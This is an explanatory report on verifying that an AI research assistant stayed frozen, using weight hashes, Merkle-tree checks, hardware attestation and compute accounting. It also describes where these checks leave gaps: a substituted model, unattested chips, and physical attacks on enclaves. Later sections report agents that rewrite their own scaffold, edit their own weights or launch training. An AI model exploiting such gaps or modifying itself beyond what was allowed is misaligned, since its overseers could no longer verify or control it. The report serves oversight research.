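# Verifying that an AI research assistant stayed frozen: weight hashes, job logs and compute accounting

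## What an auditor would have to show

AI systems can do AI research, including safety research, but using them this way carries a risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which AIs take over AI research and, within months or a few years, produce substantially superhuman systems. A laboratory could keep using AI for research and avoid the loop by freezing its research assistant, which means using one particular AI model that nobody changes and that starts no training of other models. Outsiders have little reason to rely on this arrangement unless they can check it. In the terms of verification research, the laboratory is the prover, which must show that it kept the rule, and an outside auditor or regulator is the verifier, which checks that claim.

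### Weights, chips and hashes

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have trillions. A training program sets them by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring how far its outputs fall from the target, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. During inference, which means running the model to get outputs, the chips read the weights without changing them.

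A frozen assistant therefore only runs inference, always with the same weights. The rule as stated still allows changes to its scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model.

Training and inference both run on specialised AI chips, and mostly on the same ones. The *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, says that others therefore need a way to test any claim that chips are used only for inference. Laboratories wire chips together into clusters. The definitions in a draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II*, give examples of clusters that range from three eight-chip servers in one building to every supercomputer. Software called a scheduler assigns computing jobs to a cluster's chips, and its job log records who submitted each job, when, and how many chips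 it used. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common standard SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit anywhere in the weights gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. An auditor who holds the hash of the registered weights can recognise them later without ever having a copy, which matters to laboratories that guard their weights. A hash that the prover hands over in advance is a commitment, because the prover keeps the data but can no longer change it undetected.

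A weight hash identifies a file on a disk, but it doesn't show which file the chips are using at a given moment. To establish that, an auditor would need further tools, chiefly Merkle trees (hashes of hashes, which let a machine check a huge file piece by piece) and attestation (a statement, signed by hardware, about which software and data a machine has loaded).

### Two claims of absence

Take an invented laboratory with 1,000 AI chips, observed for 30 days. On the first day it registers the hash of its research assistant's weights. At the end of the month the auditor has to be able to assert two things:

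- **The identity claim.** At every moment of the 30 days, the model in use as the assistant was the registered one.
- **The launch claim.** No training job in those 30 days was AI-launched, meaning that no AI system's own action started it, whichever account it ran under.

The laboratory may well train other models during the month, and its human researchers can start any number of training jobs without breaking the rule. An auditor who finds a training job therefore has to establish who or what started it before deciding whether it broke the rule.

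To verify these claims, an auditor would have to show that no other model answered in the assistant's place and that no AI system started a training run. Proving that something did not happen is much harder than proving that it did, which can take only one good record. A matching hash at noon on the twelfth day proves only that the right weights were there at that time. Hourly checks would give 720 such matches over the month, but a forty-minute substitution could still fall between two of them.

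So the evidence has to be complete as well as genuine. If a job log is missing one line, every remaining line can still be authentic, and on its face the log supports the launch claim as well as the full log would.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in much the same way. A verifier must establish that declared (self-reported) uses of computing power comply with the rules and, separately, that no undeclared uses exist. Checking declared uses means confirming that models and outputs were produced as the prover described and have the required properties. Ruling out undeclared uses means accounting for everything that known data centres did, then looking for hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for several months. The example laboratory operates below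 that scale, and a violation of its rule can be smaller still.

### From chips to purposes

An auditor can show that records are complete only by checking them against an inventory. For the two claims, this means starting from a known set of chips and accounting for the hours each chip ran, the jobs that used those hours, and the purpose of each job.

The auditor would first have to show that the laboratory uses 1,000 chips in total, including any it rents elsewhere. Over 30 days, 1,000 chips running 24 hours a day provide 720,000 chip-hours, each either busy or idle. The auditor would then have to match every busy chip-hour to a job in the log and establish each job's purpose: whether it was training or inference, which weights it used, and who initiated it. An error at any step undermines the later ones. If a chip is missing from the inventory, its hours are missing from the ledger. If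 a busy hour is missing from the log, it can't be matched to a job. If a training run is labeled "evaluation", its hours match a job, but the recorded purpose is false.

Parts of this look feasible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power, and how it is divided between training and inference, among the things verifiers can establish now or in the near future. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification between rival states, argues that such totals provide little information about compliance with more detailed rules, and calls for tamper-evident records of each workload.

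Some arithmetic on the example laboratory supports the essay. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100 in a well-run training job. One chip-hour is then about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the whole month is about 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unregulated. One per cent of the laboratory's month, 7,200 chip-hours, is roughly 10²² FLOP. An auditor who could account for 99% of the chip-hours would therefore have ruled out nearly every hidden run on those chips that the agreement would regulate.

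The frozen-assistant rule has no such floor. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model's weights with a little extra training, can take far less than 10²² FLOP. An AI-launched job on eight chips for ten hours uses 80 chip-hours, or 1/9,000 of the cluster's monthly total, and it breaks the launch claim just as a run on the full cluster would. The inventory of chips has a similar problem. Scher and colleagues would forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which is a strict limit by treaty standards, since 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Yet 16 chips running all month deliver 11,520 chip-hours, enough for 144 of those ten-hour jobs.

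### Three kinds of prover

How much proof each step needs depends on who is giving it.

The easiest case is an honest laboratory that wants to pass the audit but can't because its records are poor. An engineer might run an experiment on a machine that the scheduler does not control, or two weight files might share a name, with no record of which one the assistant loaded on a given day. The laboratory can fix most of these problems by computing a hash automatically whenever a model loads and routing every job through the scheduler. The auditor can also ask staff what happened. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to staff.

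If a company would cheat whenever it could avoid detection, its staff may rehearse their answers and edit its logs. The auditor therefore needs evidence from records that the company can no longer edit, such as commitments it handed over before it knew which ones the auditor would open.

Cryptographers formally define this kind of prover as a covert adversary, which may deviate from the protocol in any way but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* applies the idea to protocols in which parties who distrust each other compute a joint result from private data. They had in mind companies and political institutions that cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught. The covert adversary falls between the two opponents that earlier work mostly assumed. A "semi-honest" party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages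 it receives, while a "malicious" party may do anything. Protocols that guard only against the semi-honest party are efficient but offer weak protection, and those that guard against the malicious one were too slow for most practical use.

Their protocols guarantee a deterrence factor ε, which means that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In the basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens and inspects one at random, so a single bad copy is detected half the time and ε = 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. The guarantee limits the chance that cheating succeeds but does not rule it out.

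Whether those odds deter cheating depends on the stakes. Let G be what the cheater gains if the cheating stays hidden and L what it loses if caught. Cheating has a negative expected return once the probability of detection, ε, exceeds G/(G + L). If L is nine times G, any probability above 10% is enough, but if G is nine times L, it must be above 90%. A company that believed a secret training run would win it the lead in AI might put G very high, and even a penalty that seems severe would then do little to deter it unless detection were nearly certain.

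Aumann and Lindell rejected a looser definition, under which it would be enough that a cheat's messages differ in principle from honest ones. The honest parties might have no efficient way to notice the difference, so the protocol itself must alert them, and only when somebody has really cheated. Both requirements also apply to audits, where avoiding false alarms may be the harder one. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for monitoring clusters, holds that defending against a covert adversary takes far fewer resources, since random sampling has to catch only one instance of cheating. A reader of the proposal doubted this where AI inspectors do the checking, because they would flag so many innocent jobs that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to ignore the flags.

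Random sampling can also miss a cheat that needs only a few jobs. Suppose the auditor re-examines a random 5% of the jobs in the log, and examination always exposes a bad one. The chance of catching at least one bad job is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, if the cheat needs fifty jobs, but only 5% if it needs one. A single bad job is enough to make the launch claim false, so an auditor would do better to examine every training job, or to have the laboratory commit to many separate steps within each.

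The third prover is a state. It can control the building, the staff and perhaps the suppliers, and it can employ engineers to defeat the monitoring hardware. MIRI warns that the security measures in current chips were not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key. That warning is about checking a chip's location, but a signed statement about loaded weights depends on the same kind of key. Evidence that is good enough when the prover is a company may therefore be inadequate when the prover is a government. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, wanted a single framework that governments could use both to police domestic developers and to check each other. Baker and colleagues address the case of states determined to hide violations, and warn that the technical parts of their scheme will probably remain open to circumvention until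 much more research is done.

### What the drafts and pledges require

For now, the most likely prover is a company under domestic rules. In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) relies on a summary of the bill, not its text. Under the planned law, no model could recursively improve itself, or alter its own basic goals or the mechanisms that contain it and shut it down, until federal safeguards were in place and an agency had given its approval. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to a new federal agency. Employees who disable logging, safeguards, kill switches or containment would face criminal penalties. The logging penalty bears directly on completeness, because it would punish employees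 for making records disappear. But it can protect only the logs a laboratory keeps, and the reported summary does not list which logs are required.

A voluntary White House accord has moved faster. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported in September that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the dated commitments don't specify a test they must run. Krywko reported in September that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, so the companies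 couldn't adopt a test from the auditing profession either.

The FRONTIER Act counts unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. The Act also gives auditors access to records, personnel and systems. But a change that the developer itself ordered would break a freeze without counting as unauthorised. The bill's definitions, reporting duties and access rules do not prescribe a weight hash, a test of the job log or a count of chip-hours. Organisations that want a licence to verify developers would propose their own methods to the regulator, and these could include a check on frozen weights.

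Other drafts have the same gap. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it, would let federal evaluators request a developer's figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of work completed without human review. A laboratory could report all of these accurately without revealing whether its assistant's weights had changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced development until a federal body has set up its own review processes. Scher and colleagues propose that monitoring start by distinguishing inference on existing AIs from the training of new ones. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. This is close to what the rule needs, but the proposed thresholds would allow small training runs.

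None of these texts gives a procedure for confirming that a model's weights stayed the same. The closest is a technical design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. It could verify, among other things, that a workload is inference rather than training and that it uses only whitelisted models and scaffolds, with evidence that ties each pass of data through a model to the hardware and the time. If the whitelist had a single entry, verifying its use would amount to verifying the identity claim. The launch claim also depends on whether a person or an AI system started the job, which no record of a chip's computation shows by itself.

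## Tying a running model to a published hash: Tinfoil's Modelwrap

The simplest check of the identity claim is for an auditor to compute the SHA-256 hash of the assistant's weight file on day 1 and again on day 30, and confirm that the two hashes match.

The match proves that a file with this hash was on the laboratory's disk on both days, but only if the auditor ran the hashing program. An employee reporting the hash could repeat the one from day 1. Even if the auditor ran the program, a changed copy could have been stored alongside the original and done all the assistant's work between the two days. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes the same gap in commercial audits, where an auditor correctly certifies one model but the provider puts another into production, and users have no way to tell.

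Tinfoil, a company that sells access to AI models running on secure hardware, has a tool called Modelwrap that closes much of this gap. Tinfoil's customers want to know whether they are getting the weights a developer released or a compressed version that is cheaper to run. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) explains how Modelwrap ties a published hash to a running server, so that a customer's software can check the link whenever it connects. For a frozen assistant, the laboratory would run the server and the auditor's software would check the link.

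### From millions of blocks to one hash

An ordinary file hash covers the whole file, so checking any part means reading all of it. For a 140 GB model, that is tolerable twice a month but far too slow if a machine must check each piece of the file as it reads it. Modelwrap therefore uses a Merkle tree. It packs the weight files into a read-only disk image, cuts the image into 4 KB blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes groups of those hashes together, repeating until one 32-byte root hash remains.

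A tree with four blocks is enough to show how this works. The hashes below are invented and cut to two characters each.

| What the hash covers | Registered weights | After a change in block 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 3a | 3a |
| Block 2 | c7 | c7 |
| Block 3 | 51 | 9d |
| Block 4 | e8 | e8 |
| Hashes of blocks 1 and 2 | b4 | b4 |
| Hashes of blocks 3 and 4 | 06 | f2 |
| Root | 7e | 20 |

The change in block 3 alters every hash on the path from that block to the root, and no others. A machine can therefore test block 3 without reading the other blocks. It needs the block, two stored hashes (e8 for block 4 and b4 for the first pair) and the trusted root, 7e. Hashing the altered block gives 9d, combining that with e8 gives f2, and combining b4 with f2 gives 20. Since 20 is not 7e, the machine rejects the block. The stored hashes don't need separate protection, because with real hashes it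 is impractical for a forger to find false ones that still lead to 7e.

Real trees combine more than two hashes at each node. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, each node covers up to 128 hashes, which is how many 32-byte hashes fit into a 4 KB block. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, so a tree of this width reaches the root in four steps, while a tree that combined hashes in pairs would need 26. The stored hashes add about 32 bytes to every 4,096, which explains why Tinfoil measured a storage overhead of about 0.8% whatever the size of the model. Packing the largest model Tinfoil tested, Kimi K2 at 554 GB, took only 13 minutes and 25 seconds.

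The tree also helps an auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights. The auditor needs only the root hash, and can ask the laboratory for a few randomly chosen blocks and the stored hashes along their paths. Correct answers are good evidence that the laboratory still has the file, and they expose only a few kilobytes of it.

### A check on every read

Modelwrap uses dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature, to check the weights against the root hash. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software. When the inference server (the program that runs the model) requests weights from the disk, dm-verity intercepts the request, hashes the block and follows the path up the hash tree to the root. It returns the data if the result matches the root hash, and an error if even one bit is wrong. The inference server needs no modification.

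According to the kernel documentation, the root hash must come from a source that the user already trusts, since there is no higher hash in the tree to verify it against. The documentation also describes optional modes that weaken dm-verity. In one, the kernel logs a corrupted block but still allows the read, and in another it checks each block only the first time it is read. An auditor therefore needs evidence of how the machine was configured as well as of the root hash.

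The checks lengthen loading by about 80% on a fast disk. Once the weights are in the memory of the GPUs (the AI chips), dm-verity no longer checks them, so the model runs at full speed, but dm-verity would not detect a later change to the weights in memory. The auditor then has to rely on the hardware to block outside access to the memory, and on the software inside not to change the weights. Tinfoil publishes the source code of its machine image, and anyone can rebuild the image and get the same bytes. An auditor given the same access at the laboratory could confirm that the image contains an inference server and no training code.

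### Proof that the check was switched on

Without attestation, the auditor has only the laboratory's word that dm-verity was running. Tinfoil runs its models in secure enclaves, isolated environments whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter their contents. The processor attests to an enclave's software by hashing it as the enclave starts and signing the hash with a key traceable to the manufacturer.

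The difficulty is that, in Tinfoil's words, "attestation measures launch state, not runtime state". The weights arrive from the disk after launch, too late for the processor to measure them. Tinfoil's solution is to have the processor measure two things that are present at launch: the expected root hash, and the software that will refuse any block that doesn't match it. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* gives the sequence:

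1. A configuration file lists the root hash of the weights and the versions of the software. The hash of this file goes into the kernel command line, a string of settings that Linux receives when it starts.
2. The processor measures the firmware (the first code to run), the kernel and its command line.
3. The start-up software confirms that the configuration file on the disk matches the hash in the command line, then opens the weights through dm-verity.
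4. The processor checks a separate attestation from each GPU. If one fails, the enclave does not start.
5. The customer's software checks the signature on the report against the manufacturer's root certificate and compares the measurements with those in a public log. It then opens an encrypted connection, using a key that the report names, so that no other machine can answer in the enclave's place.

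Changing one weight would change the root hash, and with it the configuration file, the command line and finally the signed measurement. An operator who kept the old configuration and swapped only the weights would get read errors.

Some designs don't check the weights on every read. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave hashes all the weights once at start-up and reuses that hash in the attestation for each later answer. This is simpler and, like checking every read, relies on the weights in memory staying unchanged afterwards.

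### Thirty days of attestations

Modelwrap also works for secret weights. The example laboratory could pack its assistant on day 1, register the root hash with the auditor and encrypt the disk image. It would release the decryption key only to an enclave that had passed attestation. Researchers' software would then check the attestation each time it connected to the assistant, and save the attestation report for the auditor.

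Hourly hashing could miss a brief substitution, but with Modelwrap a substitute model would fail verification at the next connection, as long as someone performs the check. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* notes that customers who bypass its client software skip verification at connection time and can only examine the attestations afterwards. A laboratory would have to block such direct access.

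Tinfoil's own check also doesn't show that a model stayed frozen. Its router, the program that passes each request to a suitable enclave, takes the expected measurement from the latest release in the model's public repository. If Tinfoil released new weights, the check would still pass, because customers would be getting what Tinfoil had published. To verify a freeze, the auditor has to require that the running model match the root hash from day 1, whatever the laboratory has released since. The auditor can also check the public log of releases, where a new version during the month would leave an entry.

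*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a design closer to what a freeze requires. A public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications signs a list of approved hashes when it adopts its policy and places the list in a public log. The list covers the model, the prompt template and the software that runs them. An independent verifier then compares the attestation with the list, which the agency can no longer rewrite to match what it did.

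Neither design shows that the auditor has received every record. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing each answer together with the weight hash, the time and a sequence number. An auditor who received answers 1 to 50,000 without number 31,207 would know that a record was missing. The proposal was one person's draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and it expired in October 2026. Its numbering would cover only answers from servers that use the scheme.

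### What a signature adds

Model signing is more widespread than Modelwrap and easily confused with it, but it solves a different problem. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard, in which a publisher lists the hash of every file in a model, including configuration files, and signs the list. Publishers can do this through Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service issues a short-lived certificate tied to the identity of a developer or a training job. It also records each signature in a public log, which makes it hard for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

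A valid signature proves who published a set of files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that a server is running them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says the guarantee runs from when the producer signs the files to when the user verifies them. It advises users to verify as late as possible, ideally just before loading the model into memory. Tinfoil assumes that an attacker who controls the host machine could alter the disk even after that, so it checks every read.

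A valid signature also doesn't prove that a model stayed frozen. CoSAI wants developers to sign a model again whenever they fine-tune, compress or otherwise alter it, so a laboratory that retrained its assistant on day 12 could follow this advice and produce a valid new signature. To detect the change, the auditor has to compare the hashes in the signed list with the registered ones. A signature does help on day 1, because a laboratory that has signed the register cannot later deny having submitted it.

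### False alarms

A file's hash depends on its bytes, which can change even when the weights don't. Developers often publish the same model in several forms. *Choose a model that fits*, a guide to running models at home, gives the example of one model published as four files in the Safetensors format and as a single file in the GGUF format. If the example laboratory moved its assistant to new storage on day 9 and split the weights into eight files instead of four, the file hashes would no longer match, even though nobody had trained the model further.

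Modelwrap's root hash is even more sensitive, and can change when the weights have not. According to the tool's documentation, Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the tool fixes the exact versions of its packing programs because other versions could arrange the same weights differently on the disk. It also includes the model's name and revision in the hash, so identical weights under a new name produce a new root hash.

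Sharif's draft handles changes in packaging by hashing the tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights) in a fixed order. Splitting or renaming the files that store them then doesn't change the hash.

Compression is harder, because it alters the numbers. Quantization, the usual method, stores each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on fewer chips. Nobody has trained the result, but it isn't identical to the registered weights either, and it may behave slightly differently. The register would have to list each approved form before the laboratory uses it:

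| Change | Are the weights still identical? | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting, renaming or repacking files | Yes | A hash of the tensors in fixed order |
| Quantization | No, each is rounded | An entry made in advance, with proof of the source |
| Fine-tuning | No | Nothing can repair this: the freeze is broken |

Proving where a quantized file came from is an open problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) argues that existing signatures and records identify the publisher and the conversion tool, but do not let an outsider verify that the quantized file was faithfully produced from the signed original. The paper considers re-derivation, in which the verifier repeats the conversion and compares the results. This requires a complete recipe and a conversion that produces the same bytes every time. Some conversions also use calibration data, and re-derivation can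 confirm which data were used but not that they were harmless.

Sharif would instead record how far quantization moved the weights in each layer of the model and reject unusually large errors. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* objects that a small, targeted edit can stay below such a threshold. Re-deriving the quantized weights therefore looks like the better test, but whoever does this needs the original weights, which is a problem for a secretive laboratory. *Attestable Audits* (2025) avoids this by having the secure hardware perform the quantization, so the auditor can trust that the quantized weights came from the originals without having either set.

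A failed hash check doesn't show how serious the change is. One flipped bit and a month of retraining both produce a hash unrelated to the old one. An auditor who had kept the hashes of all the blocks (about 1.1 GB of hashes for a 140 GB model) could count how many blocks had changed, but the count would be a poor guide to severity. A light fine-tune can alter nearly every block by slightly adjusting nearly all the weights, whereas a deliberate edit with a large effect on behaviour might alter only a few blocks. The auditor would have to compare the weights themselves or test the model's behaviour to tell a damaged file from a retrained model.

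### Whom the auditor has to trust

According to Tinfoil's *Secure enclave primer*, a user trusts the manufacturers (AMD, Intel and NVIDIA) to have built the hardware correctly, verifies the software, and doesn't have to trust the machine's operator. Anyone who obtained a chip's signing key, or the manufacturer's, could sign a false report.

An auditor also has to trust the firmware, since flaws in it can undermine everything that loads afterwards. The attestation includes the firmware version, so the auditor can reject reports from versions with known flaws. The auditor also has to trust the process that built the software. Reproducible builds reduce that risk, because the auditor can compile the published code and compare the result.

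Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the protections of commercial secure hardware. The vendors replied that their products were not designed to withstand such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) describes physical attacks as out of scope for its enclave technology and announces no plans for a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about the same research, leaves unchanged an earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers a different problem that also requires physical access. AMD again considered the problem outside its threat model, but released updates in December 2025 as an additional defence.

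The vendors' position makes sense for a cloud customer, who mainly fears intruders and prying administrators. It suits an audit poorly, because the laboratory being audited also owns the building that houses the machines. This matters only if the laboratory would cheat if it could do so safely. Cheating would take specialists, equipment and the silence of everyone involved, which is a real deterrent but a weaker safeguard than the mathematics of a hash. Putting the assistant's machines in a data centre that the laboratory doesn't control can narrow the gap, as can having the auditor seal and inspect the racks. A government verifier might also object that all three manufacturers are American.

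### Machines outside the service

Suppose the example laboratory runs its assistant on 64 of its 1,000 chips, and those 64 are attested throughout the month. The attestations cover 46,080 of the 720,000 chip-hours, or 6.4%. They provide no evidence about the other 936 chips, where a changed copy of the assistant could be running.

Tinfoil's router offers a partial remedy. It forwards requests only to enclaves that have passed verification, repeats the check periodically, publishes the list of admitted enclaves and labels each response with the enclave that produced it. If researchers could reach the assistant only through such a router, the auditor would know that every answer they received through it came from the registered weights. Staff might still consult another model by a different route, and since the rule allows other models, the auditor would have to establish what they used it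 for. That would require controls on which models the researchers' tools can reach and an account of the remaining chip-hours.

Modelwrap does not help verify the launch claim. An assistant could submit a training job to the other 936 chips and its attestations would remain valid, because submitting a job does not change the assistant's own weights. The root hash also does not cover the assistant's prompts, its memory or any separately loaded adapter (a small add-on set of weights), so these can change inside the attested service while every block still passes its check.

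## Improvement without any change of weights: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent (a language model that works on software by running commands and editing files) that rewrites its own program. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured its gains when it ran on commercial models whose weights stayed fixed, so all of those gains came from changes to its scaffold.

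The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine judges each change by its score on programming problems. "Darwin" refers to its archive of earlier versions, any of which can become the parent of a new one.

### Eighty rewrites

The starting agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new version:

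1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few working descendants.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, examines the logs of a problem the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new version on 10 problems, then on up to 200 if it does well. Versions that can still edit code join the archive.

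Only about half of the new versions met that last requirement. The best ones raised the success rate from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real bugs in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agent had given itself tools for viewing selected lines and replacing single passages. It had also started to make several attempts at a problem, taking earlier attempts into account and having another model choose the best.

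Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the system to see which parts of the design mattered. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50 problems used during the search.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
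| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench success rate still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 when the modified agents made the changes. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the agent becoming better at improving itself. An auditor should worry about any agent that has permission to edit the scaffold, whether or not it is the agent being improved.

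The reported scores probably overstate the gains somewhat. The system chose its best versions using problems from the same benchmarks that supplied the final scores, and the best version's Polyglot score fell from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full set. The prompt for o1 also included the hidden tests for the failed problem, although the researchers found no sign of memorised answers. A SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, against $10,000 for a comparison run, so the larger budget may explain part of its lead.

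Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The example laboratory's assistant could complete two such runs in the 30 days, and its weight hash would match at every check.

### Notes and instructions in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine used models from 2024 and early 2025, but a newer model, GPT-5.5, has also gained substantially from a better scaffold. In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) raised its average score across six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3% by changing a single document of instructions. With instructions written by human experts, the average was about 74%. A second model studied scored attempts and proposed edits, and an edit was kept only if it raised the score on separate validation problems. The finished documents were 300 to 2,000 tokens long (at most about 1,500 English words) and had gone through only one to four accepted edits.

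Stored memory can have a similar effect. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents a store of short written rules, and each agent added to it after every simulated banking request. With corrections after failures, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. The company behind the study sells the memory system, and the agents saw the same 97 tasks four times, so a correction could contain the answer to a task they would see again. The study is a good test of whether an agent can retain what it has learned, but a poor guide to how it would do on new research problems.

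Other results are less impressive. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026), a larger model wrote notes for a small one. Access to the small model's mistakes made the notes 4.0 points better on isolated customer-service decisions, but the notes did not demonstrably improve performance in full conversations. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five rounds of scaffold rewriting with making five attempts and letting the model pick one. The average success rate on command-line tasks was 67.4% with rewriting, 72.3% with repeated attempts and 68.2% with a single attempt. Rewriting the scaffold for each game did help in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, where it beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold by 80%.

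An auditor who knows only that a scaffold changed therefore can't predict the gain, which depends on the task, the model and how poor the original scaffold was. Repeated attempts can also improve an assistant without changing any of its files.

### What can change around fixed weights

At least six things can change while the registered weight file stays the same. Some are files, which can be hashed, and others are settings, which can be logged.

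| What changes | File, setting or neither | Difficulty for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | File | Software may assemble the final prompt from several files |
| Long-term memory | File or database | It may change after every task |
| Tools | File for the code, neither for an outside service | A search engine can change while the code that calls it does not |
| Adapters | File | Making one usually involves training |
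| Computation per answer | Setting | The agent may also decide to retry a task |
| Calls to another model | File if the laboratory hosts the model, otherwise neither | A log can record the call but not the other company's weights |

Adapters are the hardest to reconcile with a freeze. The model computes with the adapter and the registered weights together, so adding an adapter has much the same effect as changing the weights, and even a rule that covers only weights should count it. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent that pauses during a task, turns what it has seen into questions and answers, and trains a small adapter on them. The main weight file never changes, but the launch claim is false because the agent started a training step.

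An agent can also change its own weights without training. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent makes a small edit to one layer of its weights. Of the four model sizes tested, only the 27-billion-parameter agent found an edit that held up. A search of the job log for training runs would miss such an edit, but a weight hash would expose it once the laboratory saved or reloaded the edited file. The rule should therefore require identical weights, not just an absence of training.

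Another model can help the assistant without changing the hash of its weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 decided what needed fixing. In the banking experiment, Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it could consult the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built. A laboratory could likewise have its newest model write notes for the frozen assistant, which would then benefit from a model that the auditor had never registered. Replacing the assistant's model would at least fail the hash check. With the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench scaffold, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% with the starting scaffold. On Polyglot, the equivalent improvement was about one point.

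Some research tasks inherently involve training. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it could also rewrite its procedure for making improvements. In one task, the agent wrote a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour, and the test software used it to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agent's own weights stayed fixed. If the example laboratory wanted its assistant to do this kind of work, it would have to agree an exemption for such training runs with the auditor beforehand, perhaps for named simulators and small controllers.

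### Two meanings of "never updated"

A rule that the assistant is never updated can be read narrowly, to cover only its weights, or broadly, to cover the whole system, including instructions, memory, tools and settings.

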